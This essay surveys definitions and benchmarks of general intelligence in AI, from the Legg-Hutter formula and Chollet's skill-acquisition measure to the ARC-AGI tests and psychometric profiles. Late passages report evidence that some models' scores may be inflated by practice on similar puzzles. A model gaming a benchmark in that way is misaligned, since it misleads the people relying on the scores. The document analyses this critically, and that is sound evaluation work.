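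The rat example shows that we don't give extra credit for a small brain, but it doesn't show that time is irrelevant. We mark a student down for taking a week over an exam question. Legg and Hutter can reply that their measure already rewards agents that learn quickly from experience within an environment. But the formula ignores how much an agent had learnt before entering that environment. This matters to François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI tests, who objects that developers can increase a system's skill by giving it more data.

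The last objection is that the formula measures success only by reward. Legg and Hutter chose reward because one can't explain a goal in words to a rat, or to most machines, but one can reward either for getting closer to it. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the reward can be for anything the environment is set up to reward, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle. But it combines the ability to work out what the goal is with the ability to achieve it. When a rat fails, an animal trainer can't easily tell whether the puzzle was too hard or the rat never worked out what the puzzle was, and the same is true of a machine.

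An intelligent agent might also score badly because it doesn't care about the reward. Legg and Hutter say that the intelligence of an agent with no goals would be unobservable and of no practical consequence, but this doesn't cover an agent that has its own goals and ignores ours. For example, a prisoner who refuses to play the warden's games for sweets would score badly, but might still be able to plan an escape.

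### Attempts at a usable test

In 2007 the nearest thing to a working test was the older C-Test, by José Hernández-Orallo, which Legg and Hutter describe as related to their measure. Test-takers complete letter sequences like those in an IQ test, except that each sequence has a calculated complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The harder sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g, because it interleaves two simpler sequences. Because K is incomputable, the test uses a substitute that counts a program's running time as well as its length. Each question has one answer that is much simpler than the alternatives, which makes the choice of reference machine matter less.

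People have taken the C-Test, and Legg and Hutter call the results intuitively reasonable but object that the test is passive, because the person or machine predicts what comes next but never does anything that affects it. They sketch a test of action that would generate programs at random, treat each as an environment, run the agent in it, and weight the reward by the program's length. Alternatively, the test could work upwards from the shortest programs, resetting the agent's memory each time so that it can't learn their order.

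In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an "anytime" test, which an examiner can stop at any point and still get an estimate. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning a calculation can get closer and closer to the true value without ever reaching it. They conclude that building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

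The designer of such a test also has to choose a programming language for writing the environments, which amounts to choosing a reference machine. The objection from the worked example therefore applies here too, and the designer ought to justify the choice. Even a well-made test might produce results that we would refuse to accept. If a simple learning algorithm beat most people in a thousand randomly generated environments, we could conclude that it was more intelligent than they were, but many of us would conclude that the test had poor construct validity.

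### Adaptation when knowledge and time run short

In Hutter's theory, the most intelligent agent has unlimited computing power. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, argues that such an agent doesn't need intelligence. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, he defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Under this definition, an intelligent system must be finite, with limited speed and memory. It must work in real time, where new tasks can arrive at any moment and answers lose value the later they come. It must also be open, meaning that nobody restricts in advance what it may be told or asked to do.

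A sorting program is an example of what the definition leaves out. It always gets the right answer, but its designers already had a complete procedure for the job, and the computer had enough time and memory to run it. Wang says that such a program computes, and that computation is the opposite of intelligence, as instinct is in animals, because both are fixed abilities. Fixed abilities may well be better where nothing changes, and no ability works in complete chaos. Intelligence is useful in surroundings that change, but not too fast.

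The two definitions agree that a choice can be intelligent even if it turns out badly through bad luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which a stranger hands you a ten-dollar note each time you say "yes". After twelve rounds, saying "yes" again is the intelligent choice, even if the stranger secretly plans to shoot you for it. Their definition allows for this by averaging over many environments, because in most of them the pattern would have continued. Wang judges adaptation as an attempt, so a system adapts if its adjustments make sense given its past experience, even when the future turns out differently and they make things worse.

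Legg and Hutter disagree sharply with Wang about whether an agent's internal workings matter. Legg and Hutter say that they don't care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside, so they would have to count Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply in an enormous table, as fully intelligent. Wang could deny that it has any intelligence, since his definition requires a shortage of knowledge and the machine already has every answer. Wang's view fits the intuition behind Block's argument better, but it has the strange consequence that giving a system more knowledge and faster hardware might make it less intelligent, or at least give it fewer occasions to show intelligence. Wang replies in part that shortage is a feature of a system's overall situation, not of every task, and that a system open to new tasks always faces it.

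Wang also objects that in the Legg-Hutter framework an agent's actions can change its rewards but not its environment. This seems to be a misunderstanding. The rule governing the environment stays fixed, but what happens next depends on everything the agent has done, so an agent that climbs the slide is then at the top of it. The complaint about time is stronger. Every real intelligence test has a time limit, and people don't consider it intelligent to solve a problem by trying every possibility, which is more or less what AIXI does.

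However, it is harder to measure machines with Wang's definition than with the formula. Wang says intelligence comes in degrees, and that one system can have more of it by adapting more efficiently or reorganising its knowledge in more complicated ways. But a fixed set of problems may not measure this, because a developer can build or train a system to do well on that set and nothing else.

### Is generality always relative to a set of tasks?

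In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that AGI is a relation between a system, a set of tasks, a distribution (how likely each task is to come up), a way of scoring and a budget of resources, and not a property of the system itself. On this view, "this system is AGI" is incomplete rather than false, like "Leeds is north of".

The best argument for this comes from a well-known result in learning theory. Averaged over all possible tasks with equal weight, every learning method does equally well, because whatever helps with one task hurts with another. So one method can be better in general only if some tasks count for more than others. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, but which environments count as simple depends on the choice of reference machine. Majumdar's conclusion is the natural generalisation of that problem.

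Majumdar then tries to prove much more, using a formal definition of AGI with nine conditions. One condition, breadth, requires the system to reach a given score on all but a small permitted fraction of the tasks that come up. Several of the theorems based on this definition are weaker than their descriptions suggest.

The proof that AGI is relative compares two task distributions, one containing only a task the system does well and the other only a task it does badly. The system is supposed to have AGI on the first. But a system that is good at one task is the standard example of something that lacks general intelligence, and Majumdar introduces the breadth condition to exclude it. The proof therefore shows that the definition counts the wrong systems as AGI if any distribution is allowed. It doesn't show that whether a system counts as AGI would change between two reasonably varied distributions.

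Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as AGI. But the proof works by adding tasks that the system fails, and these must make up more of the mix than the fraction of failures the definition permits. If the definition permits failure on 10 per cent of tasks and the system fails on 2 per cent, no change affecting less than 8 per cent of the mix can make it fail the breadth condition. A very small change can disqualify only a system that barely met the condition.

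A theorem about robustness contains a mistake. It states that a system isn't robust if any small alteration to the tasks makes it do noticeably worse. But the definition of robustness allows this in a fraction of cases, and the proof is valid only if that fraction is zero. If the definition allows 5 per cent, for example, a system that does noticeably worse on 1 per cent of altered tasks is still robust.

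Another theorem, titled "No Distribution-Independent AGI", correctly establishes that, for a finite set of tasks, a system's lowest average score over all possible distributions equals its score on its worst task. Generality independent of any distribution is therefore well defined as reaching the required score on every task in the set. This standard is very demanding, and perhaps no system will meet it for any interesting set.

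Finally, Majumdar argues from Rice's theorem that no computable procedure can certify AGI. The theorem implies that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property (one that some programs have and others lack). But the theorem concerns programs that may run for ever. Majumdar's systems have fixed limits on time and memory, so an examiner could run a system on every task in a finite set and count its successes. If the set is too large for that, the examiner can test the system on a sample of tasks, as examiners of people do.

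The basic thesis doesn't depend on the flawed proofs, because the argument from learning theory supports it without them. But Majumdar concludes from the thesis that predicting when AGI will arrive is a "category error", and this doesn't follow. A car's fuel consumption depends on the route and the speed, so regulators fix a standard drive, which lets anyone compare two cars or predict when some car will reach a given figure. Someone who claims that a machine has general intelligence, or will have it by 2030, can do the same by specifying which tasks count, how much each counts, and how much time and which tools the machine may use. The claim will then be true or false, though people may still argue that the set of tasks was wrong.

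## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, and the ARC-AGI tests

Legg and Hutter's formula ignores how much an agent had learnt before it entered an environment. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, makes this prior learning central to his definition. He argues that we can tell little about a system's intelligence from what it can do unless we also know what it started with and how much it practised.

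### How developers can buy skill

A person who plays chess well had to learn it, and can probably learn many other things too. But engineers can write the skill directly into a program, which then doesn't have to learn it. In Chollet's view, such a program isn't intelligent and only records the engineers' solution, as paper records a proof. He attributes the intelligence to the engineers, who could move on to a quite different problem.

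Engineers can also make a program more skilled by giving it more data. Chollet imagines a program that stores situations together with good responses to them. Given a new situation, it finds the most similar one in its store and copies the response. The program hardly generalises, and more data won't change that. But its developers can make it as good as they like at any video game, because they can generate as many situations as they need. Block's imaginary machine works in much the same way, except that its table is complete.

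Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. After training on 45,000 years of play, it beat top human players. Within a few days of the public being allowed to play against it, people who weren't champions found strategies that reliably beat it. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

A broader test of skill would probably have shown that Five was less skilled than its victories suggested. But skill on a fixed test, however broad, still isn't a good measure of intelligence, because developers who know what is in the test can supply enough data or rules to cover it. Chollet concludes that a test of intelligence must contain tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen.

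### The formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", once we allow for what it knew beforehand (priors), how much it practised (experience) and how far the tasks go beyond that practice (generalisation difficulty). If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice at tasks they haven't seen before, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. The mathematical version is:

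I = average, over all tasks in the scope, of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

The scope is the set of tasks considered. For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as good enough, and ω is the value we place on reaching it. C is one possible course of practice, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only the courses after which the system reaches θ, so a system that often fails to learn gets a lower score.

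The remaining terms use Kolmogorov complexity again. Take the shortest program that does the task well enough, and call it the solution.

- P, for priors, is the fraction of the solution that the system already contains before it practises.
- E, for experience, is the relevant new information that the system receives during practice, as a multiple of the solution's length. Information counts as new until the system has absorbed it, so a slow learner that needs to see the same thing five times accumulates more experience than a quick one.
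- GD, for generalisation difficulty, is the fraction of the solution that is missing both from the system at the start and from the simplest program that handles all the practice examples.

Chollet explains generalisation difficulty with points on a line. Suppose that during practice the point at −0.75 is labelled false and the point at 0.15 is labelled true. The simplest rule that fits is "true if greater than zero". That rule fails if the test contains a point at −0.1 that is true. A program that stored both practice points and copied the label of the nearer one would succeed, although storing them seemed unnecessary during practice. A task has high generalisation difficulty when the simplest way of doing well in practice is poor preparation for the test.

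The invented figures below show how the terms combine. All four systems reach the required skill at a single task, and ω · θ is 1.

| System | P | E | GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| System with most of the solution at the start | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| System with all of the solution at the start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

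A test of skill would rank these four equally. P and E add up to at least 1 in every row because, luck aside, a system that ends up with the whole solution must have either started with each part of it or learned it. The quick learner needed to be told fewer times than the slow one.

Like Legg and Hutter's Υ, this measure is incomputable and depends on the choice of reference machine. That choice matters less here because complexity enters as a fraction, and twenty extra bits are only 2 per cent of a 1,000-bit solution. The choice of scope matters more, and Chollet says openly that he wants to measure machines on tasks that matter to people.

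Chollet defends this by comparing intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person does well at many sports, including ones that played no part in human evolution, but couldn't survive on Venus. Human thought has similar limits. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a flat map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest. So he rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for every possible agent and thinks "artificial general intelligence" makes no sense as an absolute goal.

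Chollet doesn't claim that his definition of intelligence is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the ordinary notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence. That seems right. If a mathematician draws on forty years of study to prove a new theorem, most people would say the proof shows great intelligence, but the formula gives her little credit because so much of the proof came from what she already knew.

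### A puzzle worked through

In the same paper, Chollet turned his definition into a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. He couldn't calculate P or E, so he tried to hold them constant. Every test-taker sees the same few examples of each puzzle. The puzzles assume only Core Knowledge, which some developmental psychologists think people are born with. It includes the assumptions that objects hold together and persist and that some things pursue goals, as well as a basic grasp of small numbers and geometry. The puzzles contain no words or arrows, since people have to learn what those mean.

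In one of Chollet's puzzles, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. A small version might look like this, with R for red, B for blue and dots for empty cells:

```
Example 1                  Example 2                  Test
input        output        input        output        input        output
. . . . .    . . . . .     . . B . .    . . B . .     . . . . .
R . . . B    . . . R B     . . . . .    . . R . .     B . . R R        ?
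. . . . .    . . . . .     . . R . .    . . . . .     . . . . .
```

The rule "Move red three cells to the right" fits the first example but not the second, where red moves up by one cell. In both examples, red moves in a straight line and stops beside blue. The test has two red cells. Someone who sees them as one object will slide the pair to the left, making the middle row B R R followed by two empty cells. A program that treated each cell separately might move only the one nearer to blue. Both rules fit both examples, but the assumption that touching cells of the same colour belong together favours moving the pair.

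The real puzzles use ten colours and grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, with an average of 3.3 examples per puzzle. In the 2019 version, the test-taker has three attempts to construct the whole output grid, including choosing its size, and gets credit only if every cell is right.

### Scores on the static puzzles

Language models made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-1 for four years. Chollet put GPT-3 at 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o at 5 per cent in 2024, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2024). *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, reports that a program won the first competition, in 2020, with about 20 per cent by brute-force search through combinations of handwritten operations. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now runs the tests. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. Unlike the earlier models,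 o3 reasons at length before it answers. Chollet called the result "surprising and important".

Whether o3 had reached the human level depends on which people we compare it with. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that the two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent, while 1,729 workers recruited online averaged 64 per cent on the public evaluation puzzles. The comparison is rough because the puzzle sets differed, but o3 did worse than the two people and better than the average worker.

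ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but required more reasoning steps. People needed about 300 seconds per puzzle, up from 30. In May 2025, o3 scored 3.0 per cent on it. By July 2026, the best commercial models had passed 90 per cent. ARC Prize's table of results lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8 per cent in November.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The available actions vary by game and can include up to five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learnt.

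The designers tried to make each game new. They treated two games as too similar if one program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. They also rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. There are 25 public games for demonstration, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for the competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

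Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level on first encounter. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, it is referring to this threshold, which doesn't imply that a typical person could solve them all.

The score depends on how many actions the system takes compared with people. Only moves in the game count, so thinking is free. For each level, h is the human baseline and a is the system's number of actions:

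level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

To find h, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed the level from fewest actions to most and takes the "upper-median" person's count, which is the third lowest if four or five people finished. A system that takes twice as many actions as that person scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. The cap of 1.15 prevents one lucky exploit from dominating the average. The paper gives the highest possible level score as 115 per cent, but the formula as printed squares the cap, which allows about 132 per cent.

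Within a game, level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. The game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the system completed, and the overall score is the mean over all games. For a game with five levels, a result might look like this:

| Level | Human baseline (actions) | System (actions) | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1/15 |
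| 2 | 15 | 30 | 0.25 | 2/15 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 3/15 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 4/15 |
| 5 | 40 | not completed | 0 | 5/15 |

This system completes four of the five levels and scores 29 per cent. So a system that scores 30 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 may have completed most of the games inefficiently, rather than failed at 70 per cent of them.

A score of 100 per cent is also a higher standard than "human level" suggests, because people who failed a level don't count towards that level's baseline. OpenAI later estimated from the records that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes an even stricter standard at launch, with a baseline set by the second-best of the ten players and no credit for beating it. The rule above comes from the April revision of the paper.

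### From half a per cent to saturation

| Date (2026) | System | ARC-AGI-3 score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9 |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72 |
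| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00 |

The figures for Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the July, October and November figures come from its results table. The table doesn't name a harness, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got its perfect score with a provider adapter.

These gains don't extend to every model. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in November but only 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Evidently a system can be good at inferring a rule from examples it is given and still be very bad at working out for itself what a game is about.

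ARC Prize announced the results of its annual competition on 4 December. Entrants must run open models offline with little computing power. Yi-Chia Chen and the Fields Model Initiative, an Austrian non-profit project, won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25 per cent, and four teams passed 85 per cent, which nobody had reached in earlier years. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56 per cent. The Fields team came second there, 1.40 points behind, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

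The competition shows how cheaply a system can now do these tasks. It is weaker evidence about general intelligence, because the entrants built their systems for these particular tests. The foundation keeps specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard because it doesn't want to measure the human intelligence that went into designing them.

### What a model may remember between moves

That policy led to the dispute about harnesses. Before the launch, the foundation had researchers build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from zero to 97.1 per cent, but on another game the model scored zero with or without it. Because the handcrafted help didn't carry over between games, the foundation decided to test models with one plain system prompt and no tools.

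In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the plain set-up wasn't neutral. The set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and kept only the record of moves and some brief notes, so GPT-5.6 had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages when the history grew beyond 175,000 characters. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and used "compaction", in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much output.

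OpenAI stood to gain from a higher score, and its figure is for the easier public games, so it shouldn't be compared with the 30.16 per cent that Claude Opus 5 scored on the semi-private ones. But ARC Prize's own tests of Astra in September support the argument. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and uses compaction. At medium reasoning effort, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised Astra's score from 38.6 to 98.4 per cent and cut the cost from $48,090 to $19,285.

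Chollet had by then accepted much of OpenAI's case. The Decoder reports that he said general settings are fair if developers didn't make them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. He admitted "a potential parity issue" when different companies' models run with different settings, but thinks reporting the settings and costs is enough.

The Provider Adapter result seems better for comparing models with people. The human players remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and a person who forgot their thoughts after every move and had only jotted notes to go by would play badly too. It would be strange to measure how efficiently something learns while erasing part of what it has learnt. For comparing two companies' models, the Standard harness has the advantage of treating them alike. The choice between testing the model and testing the whole system arises with every benchmark.

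Researchers also disagree about what held the early models back. Models usually get each frame of a game as a grid of numbers, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that scores depend on perception rather than planning. The foundation had denied this in its *ARC-AGI-3* paper, pointing out that Opus 4.6 could play one game well from the same numbers once it had a good strategy. But this shows only that perception wasn't the obstacle in that game. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs, after an earlier stage of the 2026 competition, attributed its gains to better base models and to using images as well as text. The low scores in the spring may therefore partly reflect trouble perceiving the grids.

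### Why saturation doesn't prove AGI

According to the paper, a system beats ARC-AGI-3 when it matches human action efficiency, on average, in private games it is seeing for the first time. With the Provider Adapter, Astra met this standard on the semi-private games, and it used fewer actions than the median tester on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize still doesn't count that as AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games last a few minutes and require no language or physical skill, and someone who learns them quickly may be slow to learn a trade. Failing ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that a system lacks AGI in this sense, but passing it removes only that one reason to think so.

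The foundation says it measures the "residual gap" between AI and human-level AGI, and that this gap keeps changing, so the test needs new versions. This position is more reasonable than the similar-sounding rule that nothing counts as AI once we know how to do it, because the gap can close. It would be closed if nobody could devise a test that ordinary people pass and machines fail. But this threshold is hard to use, since a failure to think of another test may only show a lack of imagination.

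### Does computing count?

Chollet's formula has no term for computation. He mentions computation, time, energy and risk as other forms of efficiency that could be added, but leaves them out because he thinks efficiency with information is the most useful target for research. ARC-AGI-3 likewise counts only moves, so AIXI, which considers every possible environment before it acts, would score very well on it. The foundation squares the action ratio to penalise brute force, but this doesn't penalise brute-force computation that a system does internally between moves.

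The foundation clearly still cares about computing. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost and states that true intelligence means solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". Astra's 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, and the designers intended each game to take a person about 20 minutes at most. Astra is well behind the people it beat if intelligence includes economy of thought, as Wang holds, but the cost is irrelevant if it doesn't, as Legg and Hutter argued with their clever rat. Publishing the score and the cost side by side, as the foundation does, is better than combining them, because any exchange rate between moves and dollars would be arbitrary.

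### Does practice on similar puzzles count?

In the formula, whatever a system learnt before it met the task is part of its initial state, so training on similar puzzles raises P (prior knowledge) and lowers GD (generalization difficulty), and both changes reduce its score. The ARC-AGI tests can't make this correction, because their scores measure only how well a system did, and outsiders rarely know what it trained on.

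Chollet wanted puzzles that developers couldn't easily mass-produce. But a model can now invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers with a program, train on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this millions of times. The foundation believes that leading models have practised extensively in this way for ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not their developers intended it. Its evidence includes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3, which referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This is the colour code of the ARC puzzles, though the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. If the foundation is right, the scores above 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 partly reflect extensive practice rather than efficient learning, the problem Chollet warned about in 2019.

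The same suspicion applies to the games. ARC Prize attributed Claude Opus 5's jump to stronger logical reasoning, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format was public. It also reports results from Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move when a game used common mechanics, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this is consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained on. One small benchmark doesn't settle much, but it is the right sort of check, because a real gain in learning ability should carry over to games the developers didn't have in mind.

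The human testers hadn't seen these games, but many had presumably played other video games. They would have known that levels get harder, and that whatever moves when you press a key is probably the character you control. If practice on similar games counts against Opus 5, it should count against the human baseline too. Chollet's requirement that tests use only innate knowledge would solve this problem if it were met, but it is hard to see how designers could meet it when testing adults.

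### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and a colleague (2026) agree with Chollet that learning matters more than existing skill, but they reject generality as the goal. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they propose that researchers aim instead for a system that can "learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do" and can also fill gaps where people have no ability at all.

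Goldfeder and colleagues mainly argue that human intelligence isn't general. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player ever, loses to programs that are no longer hard to write. They conclude that people are bad at chess and that Carlsen is just less bad than the rest. They say people adapt very well to the kinds of task that mattered in their evolution, and mistake this for generality because they can't see their own limits. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk reply that this confuses general with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has enough of these, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

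They are right that human thought can handle only a sliver of conceivable problems, but the same is true of any finite system, including the one they propose. If "general" means able to handle most conceivable problems, nothing is general, and we can no longer use the word to distinguish a child from a chess program. Nor does Chollet contradict himself, as they charge, by calling human thought general "in a limited sense", because an ability can be general without covering everything.

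Their case for specialisation is stronger. With a fixed amount of computing, a system that uses it all on one task will usually beat a system that spreads it over many. This gives developers a reason to build specialists, but it doesn't show that generality is the wrong thing to measure, because a system that can become whatever specialist is needed must have a fairly general ability to learn.

Goldfeder and colleagues say a good definition must come with a way to measure progress, and they suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. ARC-AGI-3 already measures something close to this by counting moves on tasks that people can do. Going further first requires deciding which tasks are "important", and people will disagree about that. Tasks that no person can do have no human baseline, so any success on them would count as superhuman.

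## Intelligence as a profile of human mental abilities

The ARC-AGI tests measure how efficiently a system learns one kind of task. Psychologists measure human intelligence with many kinds of task, from defining words to mentally rotating shapes. Some AI researchers want to judge machines the same way, by listing human mental abilities and testing a machine on each.

### How psychologists arrived at a general factor

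In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on the others. Psychologists measure this tendency with a correlation, which is 0 when two sets of scores have no linear relation and 1 when they rise and fall exactly together. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. The correlations did not have to be positive, since people who spend their time on words might have been worse with numbers.

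Spearman proposed that a single hidden quantity, the general factor or g, affects every score. Factor analysis is the method for finding such quantities. These invented correlations for four tests show how it works:

| | Arithmetic | Digit span | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Digit span | | | 0.30 |

1. Suppose that g is the only thing the four tests have in common. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with g.
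2. The correlation between any two tests should then equal the product of their loadings.
3. Find the loadings that reproduce the table. For vocabulary, the square of the loading is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. The others come out at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5.
4. The square of a loading is the share of the differences in that test's scores that g accounts for. The four squares average 0.435, so g accounts for 43.5 per cent of the differences overall.
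5. Look for correlations that are higher than the loadings predict. If someone added a reading test and it correlated unusually strongly with vocabulary, the two would share something besides g, and the analyst would add a narrower factor for verbal ability.

With real tests, according to Ilić and Gignac, the general factor accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people.

Psychologists have repeated the fifth step on many sets of scores, which produced Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after three of them. The theory arranges abilities in three levels. The top level is g, and the middle level contains broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), comprehension-knowledge, short-term memory, visual processing and processing speed. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities, including smell and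 touch. The bottom level contains more than 80 narrow abilities.

### What g is and is not

Whatever g is, different sets of tests measure nearly the same thing. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that general factors from independently constructed sets of tests correlate with one another at more than 0.95, and that g predicts how people do at school and at work. Researchers have also found a general factor in dogs and mice.

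None of this shows that g is a single mental capacity. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity that would explain the pattern. Spearman believed in psychological g and thought of it as a kind of mental energy. His critic Godfrey Thomson argued that the pattern could arise without it. Suppose the mind has thousands of small, independent processes and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests will then share about half of the processes they use, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5, close to the correlation between real tests. Factor analysis will find a strong general factor, even though no process takes part in every test. Another explanation, mutualism, is that abilities start out separate but help each other grow. For example, a large vocabulary makes it easier to learn from books.

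g also doesn't measure a level of ability. Factor analysis uses only the differences between people, so if everyone's scores doubled, g would account for the same share of the variation. It therefore can't be used to define human-level ability. Ilić and Gignac describe a proposal by Gignac and Eva Szodorai to use "AGI" for the pattern of positive correlations among machines' scores, whatever their level. That is consistent with how psychologists use "general intelligence", but it would allow a population of low-scoring chatbots to have AGI, and hardly anyone who argues about AGI uses the term that way.

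### The AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list of abilities from CHC theory but leaves out g. It defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Its authors include Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped build CHC theory, and Gary Marcus. The AGI Score is the total from tests of ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent, and an AI must score 100 per cent to count as AGI.

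| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Extend a short list of numbers, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
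| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out the rotated copy of a shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Tell which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Multiply small numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (%)** | | **27** | **57** |

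GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, although it could answer questions about a long document that a user had just given it. The document stayed in its context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time, and Hendrycks and colleagues count that as working memory. They found that GPT-5 had no appreciable ability to keep what it had learnt for later. They call using an enormous context window in place of long-term memory a "capability contortion", and say that it fails on jobs that need weeks of accumulated background.

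The AGI Score is a set of task descriptions with examples, and anyone can grade a system against them by hand. It has no fixed set of questions that developers could train a model on, but two graders may disagree, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several definitions of AGI, credits this one with fixing its ten abilities in advance, so that nobody can drop inconvenient ones after seeing the results. It adds that the definition requires a broad range of abilities but does not require them to carry over to new conditions, and that it leaves unclear whether a system may wait for a person to prompt it.

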